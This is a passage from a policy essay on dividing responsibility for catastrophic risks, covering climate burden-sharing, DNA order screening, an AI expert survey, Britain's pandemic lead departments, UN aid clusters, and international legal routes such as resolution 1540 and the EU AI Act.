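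In later work, Miller lists six connections that can single out an actor: causation, benefit, ability, blame, a shared community with the victims, and "outcome responsibility", which covers results an actor produced without being at fault. Daniel Dzah, in a thesis at Central European University, reads Miller as weighing all six equally. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Thom Brooks objects that under Miller's theory a state could be to blame for suffering abroad and still have no duty to relieve it. Brooks adds that no international mechanism makes the responsible state act.

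One way to meet the first objection is to use the grounds in sequence. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, first divides the cost of a state's duty among its people according to whatever created the duty, then uses other grounds to cover any shortfall. A plan can do the same by charging whoever caused the harm as much as they can pay, then charging the rest to those who benefited or can best afford it.

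It is still hard to decide how much poor actors should pay for harm they could have avoided. Caney has defended a hybrid of the polluter-pays and ability-to-pay principles. Carl Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, replies that the hybrid requires very little of the poor even where they created the costs, and that it does not distinguish emissions that are easy to avoid from those that are hard to avoid. Knight's distinction is also useful outside climate policy, for example in deciding to help a laboratory that cannot afford an air filter but fine one that leaves its filter switched off.

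### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators had to combine these grounds in a text that almost every state would sign. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, states are to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every state therefore has some duty, but the convention left open how much the duties should differ because of past emissions and how much because of wealth. Page, in *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens*, finds contribution to the problem a powerful interpretation of the principle at first glance, but argues that it cannot by itself settle how to share the burden. Similar wording in the Rio Declaration that year was loose enough for states that disagreed about its meaning to accept it. The US government accepted a leading role because of its wealth and expertise, but rejected any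 reading that implied legal liability.

The convention also assigned responsibility for cutting emissions separately from responsibility for paying. One list contains the industrialised states, including Russia and other countries of the former Soviet bloc, which were to take the lead in cutting emissions. A shorter list contains only the richer ones, which also had to help developing countries with the cost. The former Soviet bloc countries are only on the longer list because they had emitted a great deal but had little money.

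Fixed lists of responsible states go out of date. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar are now rich, and China has become the largest emitter, but none of them is on either list in the 1992 UN climate convention. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrialised states, and the United States refused to ratify it, partly because large developing countries had no targets. The Paris Agreement lets countries choose their own targets, and nearly every country has joined. It doesn't set each country's share of the effort, but it still requires developed states to provide finance.

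A plan for another risk could borrow the two lists but decide membership by a test, such as income per head, repeated every few years. Miller's preferred principle for sharing the cost of emissions cuts works a little like this. It exempts societies with endemic poverty and equalises the cost per person among the rest, measured in lost economic growth.

### The lowest level able to do the job

Towns, provinces, states and regional bodies may all have a claim to the same task. Subsidiarity is the presumption that the task belongs to the lowest level able to do it. Under the version in the European Union's treaties, the Union may act outside the areas reserved to it only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union can do so better because of the action's scale or effects.

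Miller similarly argues that an international agreement should give each state an emissions target and let the state decide how to meet it. Higher energy prices raise questions such as whether pensioners need a subsidy, and societies will answer them differently. Miller also expects people to comply better when they have themselves agreed to the measures.

Spillovers, which are costs or benefits that fall outside the decision-maker's area, can override the presumption. Suppose safer equipment at a laboratory costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million a year in expected harm from leaks. Of that harm, $1 million would fall on the town, $5 million on the rest of the country, and $4 million on other countries. The town has no reason to spend $2 million to save itself $1 million, but the national government has reason to buy the equipment because it would save its citizens $6 million. If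 $9 million of the harm fell abroad, leaving only $1 million at home, the national government would have no reason to pay either, and the task would need an international agreement.

Usually only part of the task has to move to a higher level of government. The national government can set the standard and pay for the equipment, while local inspectors, who know the building, make the visits.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

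Some companies make DNA to order and post it to customers, most of them researchers. A customer with bad intentions could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. The task is to find out, before the company ships the DNA, who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence they ordered.

The table scores four candidates from 0 (no claim) to 3 (a strong claim). The scores are rough judgements for illustration, made on the assumption that the regulator's country has passed a law on the subject.

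| Ground | DNA makers | National regulator | Research funders | International standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the risk | 3: make and ship the DNA | 0: neither makes nor orders it | 1: pay for many orders | 0: no part in the trade |
| Benefits | 3: earn the revenue | 1: its country gains jobs and research | 2: get the research they want | 0: no stake in sales |
| Able to act | 2: see every order, but small firms lack staff | 3: can check official records and cover every maker in the country | 1: reach only the researchers they fund | 1: can write a method but not check customers |
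| Legal authority | 1: may refuse a sale | 3: can make checks compulsory | 1: can attach conditions to grants | 0: its standards are voluntary |
| Knowledge | 2: know the sequence, but little about the customer | 2: can learn about the customer, but knows less about the sequence | 2: know their own researchers' projects | 3: can gather experts from many countries |
| Acceptance | 1: lose money by refusing orders | 3: answers to courts and parliament | 2: researchers already follow their rules | 2: many countries take part |
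| **Total, equal weights** | **12** | **12** | **9** | **6** |
| **Causation counted twice** | **15** | **12** | **10** | **6** |
| **Ability counted twice** | **14** | **15** | **10** | **7** |

If causation gets double weight, the makers should check their own customers, and each company would hire people to do it. If ability gets double weight instead, the regulator should do the checking. It might license each customer once, so that makers would only have to confirm the licence.

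The regulator leads by only one point. If a few large companies dominate the market, the makers might deserve a 3 for ability and would then come first under all three weightings. Adding up scores also lets a high score on one ground offset a zero on another, so it is safer to rule out any actor that lacks the ability or authority for the job before comparing the rest.

The exercise helps more with dividing the task than with choosing a single actor for it. The standards body can write the method, makers can apply it to each order, and the regulator can make it compulsory and audit the results. Funders can require their researchers to buy only from makers that comply. The White House published a framework in April 2024 that would have made this a condition of federal research grants, but a presidential order of May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. If those who cause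 a risk or benefit from the activity should pay to reduce it, makers should probably pay and pass the expense on to customers, unless that would drive buyers to foreign makers that don't check their customers.

### Whom AI experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, participants rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Participants rated only the risks within their expertise.

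The panel's median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and its members agreed especially closely on system safety and malicious use. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the panel judged them and AI users the most vulnerable. Suppliers of computing power and data received comparatively low ratings.

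Individual comments pointed to different actors for different risks:

- **AI pursuing its own goals:** one participant stressed the role of governments and regulators, as the only actors able to defuse races between developers efficiently.
- **Cyberattacks and weapons:** another chose the organisations that deploy AI, because they control the access keys and networks and handle the response to an attack.
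- **Dangerous capabilities:** a third chose the developers of specialised biology models, who are uniquely placed to reduce the risk from their own systems.
- **Discrimination:** a fourth held users more responsible than general-purpose developers, on the reasoning that a knife maker should not answer for knife crime.

On fraud, one participant rated governments and regulators only "minimally responsible" and compared them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes they try. On this view, the job of governments and regulators is to make someone else address the risk. Caney calls this second-order responsibility, and the survey had no separate scale for it.

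The rating also combined obligation, ability and causal influence in one number, a limitation that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. A 5 for developers could mean that they create the danger, which would be a reason to charge them for safety work, or that they are best placed to prevent it, which would be a reason to have them do that work. The survey had no question about who should pay.

Few of the participants would have to do the work themselves. Of those who gave an employer, 45 per cent worked at universities, 5 per cent in government and 4 per cent at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their ratings are informed opinion about who should act, and do not show that developers or governments accept that responsibility. Saeri and colleagues also warn that developers and governments could both fail at the same time, because competition puts a developer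 that takes precautions at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

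## Name one lead and a backstop

The expert panel held developers and governments highly responsible for most of the same risks. When several actors share a task, a plan should name one lead, who is responsible for getting the whole task done even if others do parts of it. The plan should also name a backstop, who must do the work if the actor first assigned to do it fails or withdraws.

Before a disaster, a named lead stops capable actors from waiting for one another, as they do in the volunteer's dilemma. After a disaster, it gives investigators someone to question. Without one, they can face what the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

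Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they had a choice. On this view, officials are not excused because somebody else would have done the same thing. People usually blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson rejected both responses, because a minister may not have known what was happening several levels below, and blaming everyone ignores the difference between an official who designed a bad policy and one who typed it up.

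Investigators use that method too late to help the victims. In a 2014 article, Thompson proposed making particular people responsible in advance for an organisation's design, so that finding its faults is somebody's job. A good lead has this duty and looks for the parts of the task that nobody is doing.

A named lead may still be unable to do the job. Britain had a named lead for pandemics long before Covid-19, and the UN has had one for each main type of emergency aid since 2005. Both arrangements have had serious problems, for different reasons.

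### Britain's lead for pandemics

Britain assigns each risk to one ministry, known as the lead government department. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, chooses the lead. It usually picks the ministry that already makes policy on the subject, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. The energy ministry therefore leads on power cuts, and the Department of Health and Social Care leads on pandemics.

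Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19. Hallett (2024) took more than 200 witness statements on the country's preparations and concluded in *Module 1* that the system had failed the country's citizens. Too many bodies had overlapping roles, and no witness could give a substantive reason for this. The best defence offered was that the people who worked in the system generally understood it.

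Nine specialist teams supported preparedness work at Public Health England, the agency formerly responsible for disease control. They included separate teams for training, exercises, mathematical modelling and insect-borne disease. Two boards also dealt with pandemic influenza. Yet the health department had not ensured that these groups provided a permanent capacity to respond to a large-scale health emergency. Britain had no such capacity until a new agency opened in October 2021.

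Having so many committees also hid gaps in planning. One group ran a programme for rare and very dangerous infections, while others planned for influenza, and nobody properly considered whether the first group's methods could help contain a pandemic. Emma Reed, a health department official whose portfolio included pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Ministers were not overseeing these risks either, because the government had abolished the cabinet sub-committee responsible for them.

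Hallett recommended abolishing the lead department model for "whole-system" emergencies, meaning those that affect almost every part of government and society at once. There were four reasons:

1. A pandemic sets off social and economic crises that no single ministry can own.
2. Coordinating every other department is too large a job for a ministry that must also run its ordinary services.
3. Preparing for a pandemic involves trade-offs that the health department cannot settle. If it wanted health checks built at the border, it would have to direct the Home Office to build them, and the foreign and trade ministries might reasonably object. If it wanted financial support for people and businesses, the Treasury might worry about the cost.
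4. Emergencies cross the borders between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the lead must be able to work with all four governments.

Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to lead instead, because it has the prime minister's authority behind it. The prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office had taken charge anyway when Covid-19 arrived, so the country's response had a different lead from its preparation.

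The third reason is the strongest because a health ministry could not overrule the Treasury, however many staff it had. The first two are weaker because a better-staffed ministry might get the extensive help it needs.

The case for the Cabinet Office is weaker than the case against the health department. A secretariat within the Cabinet Office was already responsible for preparing for major emergencies and learning from them. It also produced the national risk assessments, which Hallett found fatally flawed and which helped to fix the country's attention on influenza. A lead in the Cabinet Office would have authority, but might still neglect the risks. An internal government review of February 2022, which Hallett quotes, found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and that "at times the Cabinet Office is reluctant to relinquish it".

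### A second lead and a trigger

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) declined to abolish the lead department model, even for the most catastrophic risks, though it agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more. It argued that the ministry that deals with a sector every day knows it best and already has the relationships and powers needed to act. The point about knowledge has some force, because an official in the Cabinet Office is unlikely to know which hospitals have spare oxygen.

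Hallett replied on 19 March in a letter to the responsible minister (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). She complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action" and wrote that it was not clear what the Cabinet Office's greater role would involve.

The Cabinet Office now co-leads each whole-system risk, according to its *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). In a national power cut, for example, the energy ministry would work with the grid operator to restore electricity, the health and education ministries would deal with hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the whole response and get decisions made quickly. The Cabinet Office has also written an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with "indicative thresholds" at which it would take over from the lead department.

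This compromise meets part of Hallett's objection. The health department can now take a dispute with the Home Office to a co-lead with more authority, and then to a committee of ministers. But with two leads, each may again wait for the other to act, so much depends on the threshold for one to take over from the other. The plans are internal, so nobody outside government can check whether their thresholds are sensible. The thresholds are also not binding, because the government's January reply left the decision to move to a centrally led response with the prime minister.

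Some of this discretion is justified. A threshold of 1,000 hospital admissions would be too high for a disease that kills half its victims and too low for a mild one. A prime minister may also recognise a threat before any indicator changes. A sensible compromise would let the prime minister act early but make the takeover automatic at a fixed point, unless the prime minister refused in writing. The lead department could then no longer delay the takeover by not asking for help.

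The government also promised to publish a document by the end of 2025 setting out what it expects of lead departments. In July 2026 it postponed publication to the autumn, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) appeared on 26 November, nearly eleven months late. Its 79 pages cover the duties of lead departments, the support that other ministries owe them, and the Cabinet Office's role in the worst emergencies. Departments are to use it partly to assess themselves.

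Self-assessment would probably not have exposed the gaps of 2019, since the people inside the system believed they understood it. The Cabinet Office's plan to have panels of outside experts examine preparations for whole-system risks, which it piloted in December 2025, is more promising. Hallett had asked for something stronger, a permanent independent body set up by law, which a government could not quietly drop.

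### When the lead disappears

An assignment can also fail because the government reorganises. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Online safety went to the culture ministry and science to the business ministry. A new AI Taskforce, close to the prime minister, is to drive overall strategy.

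By Hallett's reasoning, this is an improvement. A serious AI emergency could disrupt banks, hospitals and power stations together, and a technology ministry would have had no more power over the Treasury than the health department had in 2020. The move also kept some of the old ministry's knowledge, since Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, became minister for AI with a right to attend cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. But even Narayan's post is split between the Cabinet Office and the business ministry.

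The move also has drawbacks. The Cabinet Office is supposed to monitor how well other departments prepare and step in when they fall short, but for AI it would be checking its own work. Its new taskforce also has instructions to find opportunities for growth, which may sometimes conflict with caution. The government's announcement does not name the body that would lead in an AI emergency.

Reorganisation also leaves staff unsure for a time who is in charge. Two weeks after the announcement, a committee of MPs asked three departments where the old ministry's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued that the abolished ministry had "made sense" because it brought related policies together.

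The official list of who leads on each risk is out of date. It is on the Cabinet Office web page *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), whose update log shows no new list since August 2023. Officials edited the page on 26 November 2026 but logged only the removal of an older guide to the lead department's role. They may have settled the new leads privately, but a hospital manager or a foreign government that consulted the list in a crisis could be directed to a ministry that no longer exists.

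Hallett warned that moving ministers and officials around can undermine preparedness, so she was reluctant to recommend another change. Northern Ireland shows the damage an empty post can do. Its power-sharing government was suspended for three years before the pandemic, leaving departments without ministers. Officials kept emergency groups running with the Republic of Ireland, but could not make decisions that needed a minister, including those about funding. About 46 meetings of the ministerial council that links the two governments did not take place.

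The departments, staff and legal duties were all still there. What Northern Ireland lacked was anyone entitled to decide in the ministers' place.

### The UN's provider of last resort

In a large disaster abroad, hundreds of organisations may arrive to help, and no minister can direct them all. Before 2005 some needs regularly went unmet because they were no agency's job. This became obvious in Darfur, in western Sudan, where more than a million people had fled their homes by the end of 2004 but were still in Sudan. The UN's refugee agency had no general mandate to look after people displaced within their own country.

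A review commissioned by Jan Egeland, then the UN's emergency relief coordinator, led the main aid organisations to adopt the "cluster" system later in 2005. Each cluster is a group of organisations that work on one kind of need, with a lead agency. WHO leads on health, for instance, and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, leads on water and sanitation. The lead keeps track of who is working where, looks for gaps and asks its partners to fill them. Aid workers first used the system after the earthquake in Pakistan that October.

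The lead cannot give its partners orders. A medical charity with its own donors may ignore the health cluster altogether. To make up for this, each lead agency is also the "provider of last resort", which means it must be ready to fill any critical gap it finds if no partner will. British lead departments do not have this duty in the same form.

Under guidance from the aid organisations' joint committee, the duty to act as provider of last resort depends on safe access and funding. If donors do not provide the money, nobody expects the lead to deliver the service, but it must keep asking donors and the UN's senior aid official in the country for help. Even with these conditions, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies would not accept the duty. It agreed only to bring shelter organisations together after natural disasters.

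The condition is reasonable, because an agency that depends on voluntary contributions cannot honestly promise to feed a city whatever happens. But a planner who reads "provider of last resort" and assumes the problem is solved has misunderstood what the agencies agreed to.

In *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2* (2010), Julia Steets, François Grünewald and colleagues evaluated the system for the aid organisations, with studies in Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the Palestinian territories and Uganda. They found that leadership had become more predictable, agencies were better at spotting gaps and avoiding duplicated work, and aid addressed some needs it had previously neglected.

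The evaluators also found serious faults. Clusters largely excluded national and local organisations, and often failed to connect with the country's existing coordination systems. Many coordinators ran meetings badly and focused on process. Coordination between clusters was weak, which matters for problems like cholera outbreaks that involve both health and water. Overall, the evaluators judged that the benefits slightly outweighed the costs.

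Six country studies cannot show how the same emergencies would have gone without clusters, so the true effect may be larger or smaller than "slightly" suggests. The pattern is still plausible, because a lead without power over others can find out what is missing and tell people, which is cheap and useful, but has much more trouble making anyone change their plans.

The aid cuts of 2025 severely tested the last-resort duty. The United States, which had been by far the largest donor, withdrew much of its funding, and several European governments reduced theirs. In April Tom Fletcher, who heads the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, told staff the office would have to shrink from about 2,600 people to about 2,100. The agencies that lead clusters were cutting staff too. The refugee agency announced about 3,500 job cuts, and the World Food Programme expected to lose more than a quarter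 of its workforce.

That year the aid organisations agreed to simplify the system by reducing eleven clusters to eight. For example, they merged shelter with the management of camps for displaced people. This answers some of the complaints of 2010, since small charities have fewer meetings to attend and one cluster now covers both the tent and the site that a displaced family needs at the same time. Fewer clusters also need fewer coordinators. However, each remaining lead has a wider job and less money, and merging two clusters does not fund a service that neither had provided.

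The cuts showed that, as designed, the backstop is most likely to fail when people need it most. When a charity closes its clinics because a donor has withdrawn, WHO is left to fill the gap, but the same donor has often cut WHO's budget too.

### What the assignment should contain

Britain's government can tax and legislate, but its main difficulty was that the lead could not use those powers over other ministries. The UN clusters have no comparable authority above them, so they rely on persuasion and on money that may not come.

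| | British lead departments | UN clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Power over others | The lead ministry has none over other ministries, but can now turn to the Cabinet Office | The lead agency can ask and persuade |
| Trigger | Unpublished thresholds, with the prime minister free to decide | The lead finds a critical gap that no partner will fill |
| Deputy | The Cabinet Office, as co-lead for whole-system risks | Varies: two agencies share some clusters, such as food |
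| Backstop | The Cabinet Office takes over coordination | The lead provides the service itself, if it has access and money |

Their backstops also have different roles. If the Cabinet Office takes over in a pandemic, it can settle disputes between ministries, but it still needs the health department to run the tests because it has no nurses or laboratories of its own. A cluster lead is supposed to fill gaps such as a shortage of nurses, but it cannot settle such disputes. A plan may therefore need separate backstops for making decisions and for carrying out the work.

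Suppose the plan for inspecting laboratories that handle dangerous viruses names the health ministry as lead, although the agriculture ministry runs several of the laboratories and the defence ministry runs one. Besides naming the lead, the assignment needs at least four more provisions.

The health ministry needs **powers over the other two ministries**. It should be able to demand their inspection records by a fixed date. It probably should not be able to close a defence laboratory on its own, but it should be able to take the dispute to a named senior minister, who must decide within, say, a week.

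The plan should set a trigger that other people can observe, such as the health ministry not having inspected nine tenths of the laboratories by 31 December. A vaguer trigger, such as "if the health ministry is failing", would invite months of argument. A second trigger should cover emergencies, such as a confirmed infection outside a laboratory, and should move the lead to the centre of government the same day. Both triggers should be public unless publishing them would help an attacker.

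The **deputy** takes over when the lead is absent. The deputy should have the legal power to sign orders and spend money, which Northern Ireland's officials lacked. The plan should name a post, such as the chief veterinary officer, rather than a person, because people change jobs. It should also cover reorganisation. If the government abolishes the health ministry, the old lead's duties should pass to a named successor that day, and someone should correct the public list within a few days.

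Finally, the backstop should not depend on anything likely to disable the lead. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a budget cut stops the health ministry's inspections and, if that doesn't happen, a 10 per cent chance that they fail for some other reason. The overall chance of failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 per cent. Now suppose there is also an equally reliable backstop.

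| Backstop | Calculation | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 | 14.5% |
| Paid from the same budget | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 6.0% |
| Paid from a separate budget | 0.145 × 0.145 | 2.1% |

The numbers are invented, and the last row optimistically assumes that the two budgets never fall for the same reason. In this example, a backstop with separate funding leaves about a third as much risk as one with shared funding. For the laboratories, the backstop could be a contract with a neighbouring country's inspectors, paid in advance, which they must carry out if the health ministry misses its date.

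## Divide the work among global bodies, regional bodies and states

A health ministry that inspects laboratories gets its powers from its own parliament. For an international plan, somebody has to turn the plan into rules that laboratory managers must obey, and there are four main legal ways to do this. States can agree on a treaty and then regulate their own companies. The UN Security Council can order every state to pass a law. A regional body can legislate directly. Or a treaty can let each state choose how far to go.

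Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, mapped the institutions responsible for eight kinds of hazard, including AI, asteroids and nuclear war. They found that mandates overlap and leave gaps, enforcement is weak, and no central body has the power to coordinate. No office decides which route suits which risk, so the planner has to choose, and needs to know who acts, who checks and what happens to anyone who fails to do their part.

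### Treaties that bind states, which then regulate companies

Most treaties place duties only on states. The Paris Agreement, for instance, places no duties on oil companies. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, issued an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change, including how far they must control private companies.

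In the opinion, the Court treats the pursuit of national climate targets as an obligation of conduct, so a state acts wrongfully if it hardly tries to meet its target, but not if it makes its best efforts and falls short. The standard is due diligence, which the Court calls stringent in this case because the harm grows with every increment of warming. To meet it, a state needs laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover public and private operators, and it must be vigilant enough to make them work.

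The Court said that the wrongful act is a state's own failure to regulate private companies' emissions. It was answering some governments' argument that these emissions are not the state's doing. A government that never limits the emissions of its coal plants is responsible for failing to set a limit, not for the emissions themselves. Subsidies for fossil fuels and licences to explore for them can also count as failures.

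The Court expects more of rich states than of poor ones, and more of a poor state as it develops. A state's duties can therefore grow without the renegotiation that the two lists of 1992 required.

Checking compliance is the weak part of this route. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot settle disputes or order remedies. If a state breaches its obligations, each injured state can hold it responsible without waiting for the others. But to win compensation, an injured state must prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its own losses, and the ICJ can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

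The opinion is not binding, though IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* says it carries significant legal and moral authority. The General Assembly backed it in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to UN News' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) notes that states have binding duties even outside the climate treaties, so the United States may still have some after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. The opinion placed no direct duties on companies. Three weeks before the opinion, however, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had found that corporations have climate obligations of their own, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The private life of the ICJ advisory opinion on climate change*.

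Treaties can have stronger checks if states pay for them. Rhodes and Kemp reported in 2019 that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical facilities, had about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no inspections.

A plan for AI could not rely on the climate opinion alone, because the duty of prevention the Court applied concerns the environment. The Court also recalled a broader rule from a 1949 case, that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A lawyer might apply that rule to a government that ignores a reckless AI developer, but a treaty would be a much firmer basis.

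### An order from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind states without waiting for them to sign a treaty. In April 2004 its fifteen members, fearing that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, unanimously adopted resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution bound all 191 states then in the UN. Keeping these weapons from terrorists is close to a weakest-link task, because a trafficker can operate from whichever country has the weakest controls.

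The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. A committee of all the Council's members checks their progress.

In the resolution, the Council "decides" that states shall legislate, but uses the weaker "calls upon" when asking them to report within six months on the steps they have taken or intend to take. It sets no penalty for failing to do either, and says only that it intends to monitor the results closely and take further decisions if necessary.

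Nearly all states have reported at least once, but follow-up reports are infrequent. Of the UN's 193 members, 185 (96 per cent) have sent a first report, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The total was still 185 in March 2026. States have sent 539 reports altogether, so the 185 have followed up fewer than twice each, on average, in two decades. Only two states sent additional information between March 2024 and August 2025. Since a first report may describe only what a state intends to do, the 96 per cent doesn't measure how many states control dangerous materials.

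In March 2026 the committee had no chair, because Security Council members were still bargaining over who would lead the Council's committees, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Russia wants the experts to work under the committee's strict direction. The United States complained that one member's opposition had stopped the experts from attending regional meetings. The US delegation gave the annual briefing in place of a chair, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue 4* (2026). The committee must complete a full review of how states are implementing the resolution by December 2027.

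The committee's most useful work may be matching states that need help with others that offer it. By June 2025 it had 33 requests from 24 states seeking help, but no new ones arrived in the first seven months of that year.

*Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, by the British diplomat MacNaughtan, describes the resolution as the only universal, legally binding instrument that obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Another resolution like it would be hard to pass, because each of the Security Council's five permanent members has a veto and many governments dislike having the Council's fifteen members legislate for everyone. A similar resolution on AI would need the consent of both the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

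### A regional law

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies in all 27 member states, so national parliaments do not each have to write their own version. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

If a bank uses another company's general-purpose model to assess loan applications, the AI Office supervises the company that made the model, and a national authority supervises the bank's system.

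A company that breaks the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify them. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Commission may open an infringement procedure against a state that names no market surveillance authority. The EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine the state. The Paris Agreement and resolution 1540 have no such penalties.

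Even so, many states have been late. The deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months later, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, gave this count:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both types of authority named | 9 |
| One named, or legislation or an announcement under way | 12 |
| None named | 6 |

Each state also needs a single point of contact for the public and other governments. In March 2026, the European Commission's list had contacts for only 8 of the 27 EU member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

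By contrast, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports that states did comply with their duty to notify the Commission. The two accounts probably count different things, since existing regulators of toys, lifts and medical devices also supervise the AI inside those products. Having around 2,000 authorities is itself a problem, because they may interpret the same rule differently. Ireland alone has about 15, according to Euronews (2025), which reported that the Irish government considered the country one of the few fully ready.

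These counts don't cover staff, so an authority with two officials counts the same as one with fifty. Under Article 70 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, states must give their authorities adequate resources.

The Union has also missed or moved its own deadlines. A code of practice for general-purpose models, due in May 2025, appeared that July. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's jobs or credit, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products, according to Leaseurope's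 *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The first date is a delay of 16 months and the second a delay of 12, because the rules for AI inside other products were not due until August 2027.

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models kept their original start date of 2 August 2026, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions. This date matters more for catastrophic risk because providers of the most capable of these models must test them and report serious incidents.

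The Omnibus also moved some work from the states to the Commission. When the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, such as its own chatbot, the Commission's AI Office alone now supervises the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This is sensible because few national authorities could examine a frontier model, and 27 separate examinations would be wasteful.

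### A treaty that lets each state choose

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. Each state that joins must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The state must declare its choice and may change it later.

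The convention requires governments to do something about private companies, but a government could publish voluntary guidance and call that appropriate. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

Each state must have an independent domestic body to oversee its compliance. The state must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. If a state defaults, the others can negotiate with it or raise the matter at the conference, but they cannot fine it.

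The choice helped attract signatures from governments with very different views on regulation, including the United States under President Biden, Britain and the EU itself. The public declarations also let critics compare what each state has promised. The arrangement suits harm that stays mostly within one country, such as harm from a biased hiring program, because a lenient state mainly hurts its own people. It suits catastrophic AI risk much less well, because any one careless developer could cause a disaster, which makes prevention a weakest-link task.

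| Route | Who acts | Who checks | What happens on default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty followed by national law: Paris Agreement | States, which regulate companies | A committee that cannot punish | Injured states may bring claims if a court has jurisdiction |
| Security Council order: resolution 1540 | Every state, by passing laws | A committee of the Council's members | No set penalty, though the Council may take further decisions |
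| Regional law: EU AI Act | Companies, directly | The AI Office and national authorities check companies, and the Commission checks states | Fines for companies, and infringement proceedings against states |
| Treaty with a choice: Council of Europe convention | Each state, by the method it declares | A national oversight body and a conference of states | Negotiation |

### Africa CDC: coordination without command

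Most regional bodies have far weaker legal powers than the EU. The African Union launched the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The agency trains laboratory staff, shares information and helps to organise supplies, but cannot give orders to governments.

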